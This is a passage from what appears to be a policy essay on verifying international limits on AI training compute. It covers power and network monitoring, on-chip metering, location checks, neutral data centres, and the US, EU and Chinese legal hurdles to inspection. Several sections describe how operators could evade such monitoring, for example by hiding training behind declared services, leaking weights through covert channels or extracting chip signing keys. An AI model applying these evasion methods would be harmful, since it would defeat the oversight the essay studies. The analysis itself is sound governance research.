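where P_0 is the site's constant overhead and P_AI(t) is what the AI work adds at each moment. From the readings, the inspector has to decide whether the second term contains training. The meter does not show P_AI directly. Power supplies, distribution equipment and any energy storage stand between the chips and the meter, and they suppress some of the fluctuations that the inspector would look for. The meter then adds noise of its own. All the equipment on the chips' side of the meter belongs to the operator, who has an incentive to choose whatever hides the most.

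A sensor closer to the chip avoids much of this. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia H200 chips during training, ordinary use of models and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, a declared service for users conceals training. This case would matter most to an inspector, but the 95% figure excludes it. The signal is better than at the site boundary, but inspectors would need to fit and protect sensors inside the racks, which is much more intrusive than using a boundary meter.

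*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how far power readings can limit hidden work. These papers improve on tests with cooperative users, but a signal model and a set of recordings are still far from a trial in a working data centre whose staff are trying to cheat.

### Tapping and limiting the network

Cankaya and colleagues propose monitoring the cables instead. All traffic entering or leaving a data centre would pass through a gateway that hashes it and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. They could later pick a hash and require the operator to produce the original data in a secure facility, where software would check the data without showing it to the inspectors.

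The gateway would also overwrite the spare fields in each data packet and even out the packets' timing, because an operator could use either to send hidden messages. Usually, a device like this is only as trustworthy as its processor, and neither side would accept a processor built by the other. Cankaya and colleagues avoid this problem by using passive optical splitters, which give each side its own copy of the light signal. Both can then confirm that the other's components did what they were supposed to.

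The gateway would make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building, but would not stop the work itself. A model's answers also leave some room for hidden messages. In the worst case that Cankaya and colleagues consider, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days, although they expect exactly repeatable calculations to reduce that room. The design also assumes that the gateway is the only way out, which inspectors would have to confirm by monitoring the site.

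Nobody has built the gateway yet. The software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than one typical data-centre link. Other researchers have built similar traffic filters that run at full speed, which makes this gap less of a concern. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler option of restricting the network. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal connections and a very slow external one, sufficient to send text answers to users but not to exchange training updates with other groups. Inspectors would need physical access but would not need to see the code. Such a cap prevents large training runs instead of detecting them. However, training methods that need less communication, such as DiLoCo, make the cap less effective. According to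 Ansari, nobody has published a quantitative analysis of how low the limit would have to be to stop frontier training without stopping legitimate scientific computing.

### Chips that report on themselves

Most of this apparatus would be unnecessary if the chips could count their own operations and report the total reliably. Ansari compares several designs. James Petrie's design spreads up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block disables part of the chip when an authorised allowance of computation runs out. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100. An attacker could not easily disable so many blocks, but each is exposed and has little room for its own defences.

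Another design, FlexHEG (short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee"), puts a separate processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that wipes its secrets if anyone breaks in. The processor monitors everything that enters and leaves the chip. One enclosure is easier to harden than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure and might slow the chip down. The cheapest option would be to adapt the performance counters that H100s already contain. Ansari considers this the weakest option against a hostile operator, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and an operator can reach them through the chip's firmware.

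Attestation would let inspectors learn about the computing work being done, and a limited form is already available commercially. Recent Nvidia chips support "confidential computing", which hides code and data even from the hardware's owner and can produce a signed statement about which code is running. Companies buy it to protect their data in rented data centres. Ansari describes the H100's version as limited to work on a single chip, while a frontier training run uses thousands.

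All on-chip methods are vulnerable to tampering because the suspect owns the chip. According to Ansari, companies would mostly look for flaws in the software, well-funded groups could also attack the circuits with laboratory equipment, and states could take individual chips apart and alter them. Even a state could not alter thousands of chips one by one, but it could have a hidden flaw built into a whole production run. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey which concludes that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary who tampers with a chip during design or manufacture.

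Ansari therefore argues that the hardware needs to show signs of tampering but doesn't have to make it impossible. This is a sensible standard, but it still requires inspectors who are allowed to open the rack and look for those signs.

Onni Aarne and James Petrie point out in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) that if nearly all significant work at a data centre produces verifiable records, its operator can show that no significant forbidden work took place there. The hardware producing the records must be secure, and the records provide no evidence about data centres without it. Scher and Thiergart think one version of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) could be ready for installation on existing chips after less than two years of design and testing.

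Location checks are a more modest form of attestation. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply comes back within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Several servers together give a better estimate. Ansari cites a study's estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The main vulnerability is the chip's secret signing key. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts the key can send replies from somewhere else.

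The check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that the check's immediate use is in export controls, to keep chips from reaching untrusted buyers, and that it could later support international agreements about who may have advanced hardware.

### A data centre that both sides trust

Several of these methods need a place where software can examine one side's secrets without the other side seeing them. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, build their whole scheme around such a place, which they call a neutral mutually verified data centre. The parties would construct, maintain and secure it together. The scheme works as follows:

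1. Verification hardware in the operator's data centre records cryptographic commitments to the code, data and models in use. Like the hashes above, these fix what the data was without revealing it.
2. The operator sends the actual data to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. The neutral data centre confirms that the data matches the commitments.
4. It runs tests supplied by the inspecting side, which can also stay secret, and releases only the result.

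The inspecting side would learn, for example, that a model passed a required safety test or that a training run stayed under the limit, without seeing the model. As with the gateway, this depends on the commitments covering everything. Harack and colleagues assume that both sides have inspected all the hardware involved and keep monitoring it.

They offer two ways to produce the commitments. One uses the confidential computing already available in leading chips, and the other uses new network devices similar to those Cankaya and colleagues later designed. Parties could run both in parallel so that a flaw in one would not ruin the scheme.

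Harack and colleagues see a great practical advantage in devices separate from the AI chip. They think engineers might design, build and deploy such a device after only several months of focused effort, whereas new features inside AI chips would take several years to spread. A separate device can do one narrow job and needs no cutting-edge manufacturing, so the two sides could make it together in an older plant or test it thoroughly afterwards. By contrast, nobody can verify the complete structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it.

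They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their optimism is more credible because they chose deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms, distributed training with almost no loss of efficiency, and the need to check even secret military uses of AI.

Still, the several months apply to a device, not to the neutral data centre, for which they say researchers have yet to draw up a realistic roadmap. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Someone also has to decide which country will host the data centre. The host government could presumably seize the building or cut off its power, and Harack and colleagues note that the location affects how states view the possibility of a party leaving the agreement.

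### How ready the methods are

Ansari's survey is the most systematic attempt to separate methods that exist from those that are still ideas. It covers 20 mechanisms (7 for monitoring, 6 for verification and 7 for enforcement) and rates their readiness on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. A few mechanisms get different ratings for different versions.

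Ansari names six core mechanisms for verifying a multilateral treaty. On-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG records and built-in off-switches all require R&D. Physical inspection is deployable now, and so are parts of the sixth, control of the chip supply chain. The main finding, that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature, is true of much of the list but not all of it. It would be more accurate to say that the immature methods are the ones that would spare a country intrusive inspection.

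Ansari adopts an earlier estimate by Aarne and others that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to reach enough chips. If the work had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the mechanisms would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. In Ansari's pessimistic scenario, chip manufacturing and distributed training will have spread too far by about 2032 for anyone to impose such mechanisms, so only the fastest schedule would be in time. In the optimistic scenario, that point comes in about 2036. Both dates are rough guesses, and the ratings are one author's reading of public literature. Secret government programmes may be further along.

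The newer work on power readings and network gateways probably would not change many of the ratings, because it consists of models, recordings and simulations.

### Who has to agree

Wasil and colleagues instead sort ten verification methods by whose agreement they need. Some, such as satellite images, customs data and financial intelligence, are "national technical means", which a state can use by itself. Others depend on access and work only if the suspected country admits inspectors to its data centres, chip plants or AI companies. The rest depend on hardware and require an agreement that includes the countries or companies that make the chips.

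Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state searching for hidden sites can use satellites without anyone's permission, but needs access to airspace for drones and aircraft, and the cooperation of utilities for electricity records. They list no such requirements for the checks on declared facilities.

The two studies disagree about whether energy monitoring needs consent. Wasil and colleagues count it among the national technical means, because a state could obtain grid data by espionage. Both studies are partly right, since stolen data needs no consent, but a utility can supply better data, which the inspecting state can show openly to others.

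The table below mostly follows Ansari on the readiness of the technical methods. Its last two columns extend the distinctions made by Wasil and colleagues and by Koopmanschap and Barten to the methods in this section.

| Method | Readiness | Who must consent | What that party reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Nobody | Nothing beyond what is visible from above |
| Drones and aircraft | In use | The state that controls the airspace | Close views of the site and its surroundings |
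| Utility records | Usable for coarse checks | The utility, and probably its government | Customers' electricity use |
| Staff interviews | Ready, with uncertain results | The host state and the employer | Whatever staff know, including unrelated secrets |
| Inspectors and cameras | Ready in basic form | The host state and the site's owner | Number, type and layout of chips |
| Power sensors on site | Ready for coarse checks, in research for hostile operators | The host state and the site's owner | Scale, timing and perhaps type of work |
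| Network gateway | Simulated | The host state and the site's owner | Hashes, and selected data to a secure facility |
| Rerunning declared work | Requires R&D | The host state, the developer and whoever runs the trusted cluster | Code, data and model weights, to the cluster |
| Location checks | Near-term in software | The chip maker and the chips' owner | Approximate location of chips |
| On-chip metering | Requires R&D | The chip maker, its government and the host state | Chip designs, and how much computing each site does |
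| Mutually verified data centre | Needs a few years of serious effort | All parties | Encrypted models and data, and the methods of testing them |

Methods that need nobody's consent reveal almost nothing about what a known data centre is computing. Inspectors can learn this only with the host state's permission or with equipment that somebody else has agreed to build into the hardware.

The need for consent weakens the redundancy that Baker and colleagues hope to get from six layers. A flaw in a power meter does not affect a network tap, but a government that expels the inspectors can remove both on the same day and forbid its engineers to give interviews. Its rivals would be left with their intelligence agencies and any whistleblower who managed to reach them.

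Suppose three checks each independently miss a violation 20% of the time. All three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if all three depend on the same permission, which has a 30% chance of being granted, as in the earlier example, the overall chance of detection is just under 30%, compared with 24% for one check alone. Adding more checks that need the same permission would hardly help. A method that needs a different party's permission, or nobody's, would help more even if it were technically worse.

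A feasibility rating therefore assumes that a country will give permission, without assessing how likely that is. Ansari gives a separate political rating to only one of 20 mechanisms, remote disablement, which lets an outside authority switch off or slow down a chip. The mechanism requires R&D technically but is speculative politically, because few countries would give a foreign power such control. If physical inspection had a political rating too, it might well be "currently deployable" for a visit to a willing ally and "speculative" for a visit to a Chinese or American military data centre.

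Better technology can make permission easier to get. A host gives up much less by allowing a gateway that passes on only hashes than by letting an inspector read the code. On-chip methods reduce the need for visits further, but they need the agreement of other parties. Harack and colleagues say that new on-chip mechanisms might require the active participation of firms such as Nvidia and Huawei. James Petrie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect that international use would probably also require an oversight body, monitoring of all the relevant chip plants and a register of powerful chips. A country could then avoid having most of the inspectors in its data centres if it accepted them in its chip plants.

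## Making an international promise binding on companies inside a country

A government that agrees to inspections is promising access to buildings it mostly does not own. The five American companies that hold most of the world's AI compute would not be parties to a treaty, so it would bind them only after officials, legislators and judges had each acted. The table shows the steps in the United States and when the country took them for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and provides for international inspections of private chemical plants.

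| Step | Who acts | Chemical Weapons Convention | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The President or an envoy | 1993 | It gives courts nothing to enforce |
| Ratification | Two-thirds of the Senate, then the President | 1997 | 34 of 100 senators can block it |
| Implementing legislation | Both houses of Congress | 1998 | Congress passes nothing, or adds exceptions |
| An agency with powers | The President and the departments | 1999 | A later president withdraws the rules |
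| A lawful inspection | A judge, if the owner refuses entry | Possible from 1999 | The evidence is too thin for a warrant |
| A penalty | An agency or prosecutor, then the courts | A conviction overturned in 2014 | The fine is trivial, or a court reads the statute narrowly |

Presidents of both parties supported the treaty, but it still took six years after signing before an agency could ask a judge for a warrant. At the faster rate of algorithmic progress in the earlier example, six years would lower the danger level from 10^27 FLOP to not much more than 10^24. An agreement that took this long could have a threshold that was far too high by the time it took effect.

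### From signature to statute

The leading case on what a treaty does inside the United States is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, had held that the United States violated a treaty by failing to tell 51 Mexican nationals of their right to consular help, and that they were entitled to a review of their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. The Texas courts refused to grant a review to José Medellín, whom they had sentenced to death for murder, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld their refusal. Texas executed him later in 2008, which put the United States in breach of its international obligation.

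The Court reasoned that a treaty can bind the country internationally without being law that American courts apply. It becomes domestic law only if Congress passes a statute to implement it, or if the treaty's text shows that it is "self-executing" and the Senate approves it on that basis. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The justices read this as a promise that the political branches would act later. They also noted that the Charter's only remedy is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

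Diplomats drafting a compute agreement would naturally choose wording such as "each party undertakes to ensure", because it leaves every country free to use its own legal system. They could instead make the agreement self-executing, so that it applied as domestic law without further legislation, but American lawyers usually hold that a treaty cannot create a federal crime or spend public money by itself. A self-executing agreement would also have to settle details that treaties rarely contain, such as which agency may enter a data centre and what happens to an owner who refuses. Even a good implementing statute would not be permanent, because Congress could repeal it, and American courts apply a later Act of Congress over an earlier treaty.

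A president cannot easily bypass Congress to give a treaty the force of domestic law. In *Medellín* the Court applied Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 scheme, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress opposes it. Bush's order fell into the weakest category because the Senate had approved the treaties on the understanding that they would not by themselves have domestic effect. He could still pursue compliance by other lawful means, but he could not make the treaties binding on the Texas courts.

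US presidents conclude many international agreements without asking two-thirds of the Senate. They can instead seek ordinary majorities in both houses, which could pass the implementing law in the same bill. This is probably the most practical route for compute. Presidents can also act alone, but the precedents for this are narrow. The Supreme Court has accepted such agreements when they settled citizens' financial claims against foreign governments. It relied on presidents' long practice of settling these claims without objection from Congress, and no similar practice exists for closing data centres.

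Jackson wrote his scheme in a case about President Truman, who had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike. The Court ruled against Truman because no statute authorized the seizure. A president who ordered companies to switch off their chips based only on an international agreement would be in a similar position. Koopmanschap and Barten's shutdown fallback would therefore need a new law in the United States, or at least a broad reading of an old emergency statute.

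### Getting inspectors through the door

The rule on entering business premises comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In September 1975, a federal workplace-safety inspector visited an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho, which the agency had selected without receiving a complaint. The firm's president, Bill Barlow, refused to let him into the employees' area because he had no warrant, and refused again months later after the agency obtained a court order. The Court sided with Barlow, holding that the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, protects businesses as well as homes, even though the safety statute had authorised inspections without a warrant.

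The warrant requirement is less of an obstacle to routine inspections than it may seem, because the agency only has to show that it chose the site according to reasonable legislative or administrative standards. It does not need evidence that the owner has done anything wrong. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise. A statute that let inspectors visit declared data centres chosen by lottery would probably meet the requirement for reasonable standards.

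Permanent monitoring is harder to justify in the same way, because the Barlow's case was about a visit. Many methods for checking declared compute depend on cameras, power sensors or a network gateway that stay in place all year, and a warrant for a visit does not obviously cover them. Congress would probably have to make this equipment a condition of a licence to operate.

Licensing might also remove the need for a warrant. The U.S. Supreme Court has long allowed inspectors to enter the premises of "closely regulated" businesses, such as liquor and firearms dealers, without a warrant, on the theory that anyone who enters such a trade expects to be inspected. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court extended this to stone quarries, even though they had no long tradition of regulation, because federal regulation of them was pervasive and regular enough. Congress could therefore argue that a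 strict licensing system had turned large AI data centres into a closely regulated industry. That argument could fail, because by 2015 the Court had recognised only four such industries, and it refused that year to add hotels.

### How Congress let in the chemical inspectors

Congress had to solve most of these problems when it passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998. The Act's rules on inspections are in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, and they are the closest American precedent for admitting international inspectors to private data centres. A routine inspection goes roughly like this:

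1. The international inspectorate notifies the State Department, which must authorise every inspection and normally gives the plant's owner written notice within six hours.
2. The government asks the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason".
3. If the owner refuses, the government applies for an administrative warrant. Its affidavit must show, among other things, that the plant is one that has to report its chemicals and that the inspectorate selected it by the agreed procedure. If so, the judge has to issue the warrant promptly.
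4. The inspectors enter with an FBI agent. Staff of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not come along, presumably so that owners need not fear a search for unrelated violations.
5. Anyone who wilfully blocks the inspection breaks the law.

This procedure would suit declared compute well. Inspectors could visit a data centre that had reported its chips without suspecting a violation, just as they can visit a chemical plant that has reported its chemicals.

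Hidden compute would be harder to inspect. The Convention also lets a country request a challenge inspection if it suspects another of cheating. If the owner refuses, the Act requires a criminal search warrant, for which the government must show probable cause to believe that a violation has occurred or is occurring. If the program described earlier, which wrongly flags 1,000 industrial buildings, also flagged one that contained a hidden cluster, any given flagged building would, on the flag alone, be about 0.1% likely to be the right one. That is far below probable cause. The inspectors would first need more specific evidence, such as a whistleblower's account or the building's electricity records. The accusing country might have better evidence from its spies but be unwilling to show it to an American judge.

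American law makes it harder to search for unknown sites than to inspect the ones inspectors already know about. No country had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention by 2025, so the part of the American implementing Act that covers these inspections has not been tested in practice.

### The exceptions Congress added

The Act also contains limits that made foreign inspectors more acceptable to Congress and industry. Several would weaken a compute agreement much more than they weaken a chemical one.

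For most kinds of chemical plant, a judge can issue a warrant only if the site has had at most one routine inspection that calendar year, and for the lower-risk kinds the national total may not exceed 20. Under the same cap, inspectors would need more than two years to visit each American site in Epoch AI's catalogue once. A chemical plant is hard to convert and clean up between visits, whereas 10,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in three days. Inspectors could use infrequent visits to count chips, but they would learn very little about what the chips had done.

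Inspectors may examine records and equipment related to compliance, but not research, financial, pricing or personnel data unless the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it. Research data is mostly irrelevant to inspecting a chemical plant, but in an AI company it would arguably include the code, training data and logs that inspectors need to rerun a sample of declared work. Negotiators could solve this by listing the required records in the AI treaty itself.

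The Act also forbids sending samples collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a ban on exporting model snapshots or logs for analysis. Under such a ban, the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose would have to be in the United States, at least for American data. If China passed the same rule, the parties would need a second centre there. Congress would also have to state whether encrypted files or hashes count as samples, because a clause written for chemicals would leave that open to dispute.

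The largest exception, set out in the U.S. Code, lets the President deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains no such general right of refusal, so a president could use this power lawfully under U.S. law and still put the United States in breach of the treaty. A president may rarely need the exception for chemical plants, but would be much more tempted to use it for AI, because almost any leading data centre holds models that matter to national security. The President could exempt the sites that other countries most wanted to inspect, and those countries could adopt the same exception.

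The U.S. Code also bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for purposes related to the Convention, as a condition of receiving a federal contract or benefit. Under an identical rule for compute, officials could not require a cloud company to consent to searches as a condition of selling to the Pentagon. Congress could leave this rule out of a new Act, although the Constitution also puts some limits on such conditions.

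Copying the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act would still be better than starting from nothing. It has supported routine inspections of American plants for about 25 years, and it provides for warrants, as Marshall v. Barlow's requires. Congress chose the provisions that weaken the Act, and a later Congress could choose differently if it wanted the agreement badly enough.

### When a court reads the statute narrowly

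A statute can also fail at the last step, when someone challenges a penalty. After Carol Anne Bond discovered that her husband had made another woman pregnant, she repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, car doors and front doorknob. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing a chemical weapon, and she pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal (Congressional Research Service, 2014).

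The U.S. Supreme Court decided in *Bond v. United States* that the Act did not cover her, although its ban on toxic chemicals for anything but peaceful purposes seemed to. The Constitution leaves local crime mainly to the states, and the justices would not read a federal law as intruding on that role unless Congress had clearly said so. They did not decide whether a treaty can give Congress the power to pass an implementing law that it could not otherwise pass.

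This decision mainly affects how a compute law should be drafted. Congress can very probably regulate large data centres under its ordinary power over commerce, because companies buy chips from abroad and sell computing services across state lines. A secret training run also doesn't look much like a quarrel between neighbours. Judges would have less to interpret in a limit stated in FLOP and chip counts than in a ban on "dangerous AI development", which would invite a narrow reading. The decision could matter more if Congress adopted the strictest proposal, which starts monitoring at 16 H100s, because the law would then reach university departments and small businesses whose activities seem far removed from an international treaty.

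The size of the penalty may be a more practical problem. Congress originally set the civil fine for refusing a chemical inspection at no more than $25,000 per violation. Even if the government could charge that every day, the total would be about $9 million a year, which is very little for a company with a data centre worth billions. The Act also provides for criminal penalties, and managers might take the risk of prison more seriously.

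### Trade secrets as property

A company that admits inspectors may lose trade secrets to them. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 case about data that a pesticide maker had given to regulators, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects trade secrets recognised by state law as it does other property, so the government must pay just compensation if it takes them. Boyd writes in the *Indiana Law Journal* that the duty to pay arose when the government used data after explicitly promising not to. The Court was less sympathetic about data that Monsanto had handed over knowing that the law permitted its disclosure.

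Trade-secret law can make inspections expensive, though it does not prohibit them. A compute statute could reduce the expense by stating from the start which information inspectors will see and who will receive it. Companies would then find it harder to claim that the government had broken a promise.

The chemical Act is more generous to owners. Under the U.S. Code, a company can sue the federal government for secrets taken by an international inspector. It must first give a year's notice, during which the government seeks redress through diplomacy and other means. If the company then presents a credible initial case that an inspector divulged or took its information without permission, the government must disprove it and cannot plead sovereign immunity. The government can try to recover the money it pays from those responsible. It must also impose sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector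 whose conduct made it liable, and for at least five years on a foreign government that knowingly helped with the leak. The President can waive the sanctions on a foreign government.

This arrangement is tolerable when the secret is a chemical process, but the weights of a leading AI model might be worth billions of dollars. Because someone can copy a file without leaving a trace, the government would find it very hard to prove that an inspector had not copied the weights. If Congress adopted the same rules for compute, taxpayers would be insuring AI companies against espionage by inspectors. The cheapest way to limit that risk would be to prefer methods that give inspectors no access to secrets, such as a gateway that passes on only hashes.

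### What has changed since 2024

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, gave an early account of these difficulties. They wrote at a hopeful moment for regulation based on compute. The EU had just adopted a threshold of 10^25 operations, and President Biden had ordered American developers to report training runs above 10^26. (The article describes both figures as operations per second, but both rules count the total.)

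Their main domestic worry was that private companies, which do nearly all the important AI development, would resist surveillance of their chips. They compared a government order to build monitoring into chips with the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple help unlock a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court hearing, so the legal question remained open. The comparison is only partly apt, because the FBI was relying on a general law from 1789, while Congress could pass one that specifically required monitoring features. The case is better evidence that regulators need a clear statute than that courts would strike one down.

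Bernabei and colleagues recommended that chips report only limited information, such as whether a run had passed the threshold, or snapshots of the model's weights. Reporting whether a run passed the threshold reveals little, but sharing the weights would hand over the company's most valuable asset, and the company would have a strong claim to compensation if they leaked.

They were fairly optimistic about cooperation from industry, because the leading American developers had signed voluntary safety commitments and Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked the Senate for an international agency. They were more concerned about time. The United States first proposed international control of nuclear material in 1946, and the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency did not come into force until 1957. They concluded that the main constraint on regulation was political rather than technological.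 This was too optimistic about the technology, since several of the on-chip methods they had in mind still lack a working prototype.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The order had required companies to report large training runs and computing clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, but it set no limits. It relied on a president's reading of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, and Trump could end it without a vote in Congress.

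The AI Diffusion Rule was even shorter-lived. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025 to restrict the export and use of advanced chips worldwide, and the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A law firm's 2026 briefing on Mondaq describes the restrictions as revoked, with no replacement yet, so companies could not be sure what would follow. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved exports of some advanced chips to mainland China. A foreign government that had made concessions in return for either policy would have lost what it bargained for within two years.

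### Export controls and the gap in their authority

Export controls are the strongest legal tool the United States already has for compute, and they are an example of an enforceable rule. The briefing on Mondaq puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. For a $300 million shipment of chips, the maximum would be $600 million. The government usually does not have to prove intent to impose a civil penalty, while a criminal conviction can lead to 20 years in prison. The controls still apply once the chips are abroad, so a foreign data centre can be liable for buying chips it knows were exported illegally.

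But these powers cover where chips go and who gets them. They offer no obvious way to stop an American company from training a model at home with chips it bought legally, and a compute limit would have to do that.

It is unclear how far US export controls extend to customers who use chips remotely. Nvidia told CBS News (*Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*) that it was implementing the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access and supported legislation to give those rules explicit authority under federal law. The push for such legislation suggests some doubt about whether the department already has that authority. Export law developed around goods, software and technology that cross a border. When a customer in another country rents time on a chip in Malaysia or Texas, the chip stays where it is, so one can argue that nobody has exported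 anything.

A company that wanted to fight the rules could make that argument in court. Since 2024, American judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear statute. But Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging regulations, so the company might have to wait to make its case until the government tried to punish it. Nvidia has said it is willing to comply, which makes an early challenge from the largest chip maker less likely, but cloud companies or their customers might still bring one.

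Congress has begun to put more of the policy on chip exports into statute. In 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved bills to codify controls on advanced chips and to require location tracking for exported ones, and versions of them entered the Senate's annual defence bill. If they become law, a future president will not be able to drop those controls as easily as the Diffusion Rule was dropped, but the laws would still be about exports.

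### A voluntary accord and a binding regulation

The most prominent American commitment on AI safety in 2026 was not law, so it needed none of these legal steps. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. These four layers do not include a limit on compute. The accord creates no penalties, names no agency to supervise compliance and does not require companies to publish the audits.

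Agreements between companies and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers, must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former committee official says the committee's lawyers would strike out the pact's statement that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, because nobody could show that a company had violated it. The pact's one firm promise is that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards.

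The accord may still have some legal consequences. A company that publicly claimed to follow it but did not might face a complaint for deceiving customers, though any penalty would be for the false claim rather than the unsafe model. According to the text, it may also make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Auditors who already knew how these companies work would make that transition easier.

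The EU has gone much further. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk. Unless the developer shows that its model is an exception, it must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

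Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself (with access to the source code if necessary), and order a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Companies can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine. The Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without separate implementing laws.

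Even so, the Act would not implement a treaty that limited compute. It permits training above 10^25 FLOP and attaches duties to it. It covers models that companies place on the European market, so a developer that trained a model in another region and kept it for its own research could fall outside the Act. It also excludes military and national-security uses. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are mainly to examine documents and the models themselves, so the EU would need new legislation to count chips in a data centre. But the EU already has penalties large enough to matter and an authority with experience of questioning AI developers, whereas the United States would have to create both.

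### China's power over its own companies

China's government seems to have less trouble compelling companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Rules from 2023 require providers of public generative AI services to explain their training data and algorithms when regulators inspect them, and many must pass a security assessment before launch. The authorities have also been willing to hurt large technology companies. In 2021 they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi days after it listed in New York, and a year later they fined it about 8 billion yuan (then about $1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. If Beijing decided to close a private data centre, the owner would seem very unlikely to win a case like Barlow's.

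Beijing's power over companies is no evidence that it is using that power to enforce the agreement, so foreign governments have little reason to find it reassuring. The same law that could force a company to obey a compute limit could also force it to help the state conceal a violation. If the government ran a secret project itself, its control over private companies would make the project easier to hide.

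Enforcement in China is also hard for outsiders to observe. When an American company refuses an inspection, the dispute tends to produce a warrant application, a lawsuit or a published judgment. Chinese officials can give companies private instructions that never appear in a court record, and journalists and lawyers there have much less freedom to report that an official rule is not being enforced. Koopmanschap and Barten left open how each country would confirm that the other was enforcing the agreement domestically, and published Chinese law does little to answer that question.

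China would probably need its own implementing legislation. Its Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. It is unclear whether an international compute inspectorate would count as such a body, so an engineer at a Chinese data centre who handed over logs before the government settled the question might be breaking the law.

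Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt whether an American president who signed an agreement in good faith could carry it out, because President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts review a conviction.

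## What can be done when a state breaks the agreement

When a state breaks a treaty, only other states can respond, and none of them has authority over it in the way a regulator or court has authority over a company that breaks national law. Technical papers usually don't discuss how those states should respond. Koopmanschap and Barten, for instance, leave it to other researchers to say what should trigger a response and how signatories would settle disputes.

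A violation by the United States or China would matter most. Both have nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council, and American companies own most of the world's AI compute. A remedy that would deter a smaller country may have no effect on either of them.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Unless a treaty provides otherwise, each government judges for itself whether another has broken the agreement, and the accused government usually disagrees. Some treaties give the decision to an international body. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member Board of Governors can find a country in non-compliance by majority vote, and no member has a veto.

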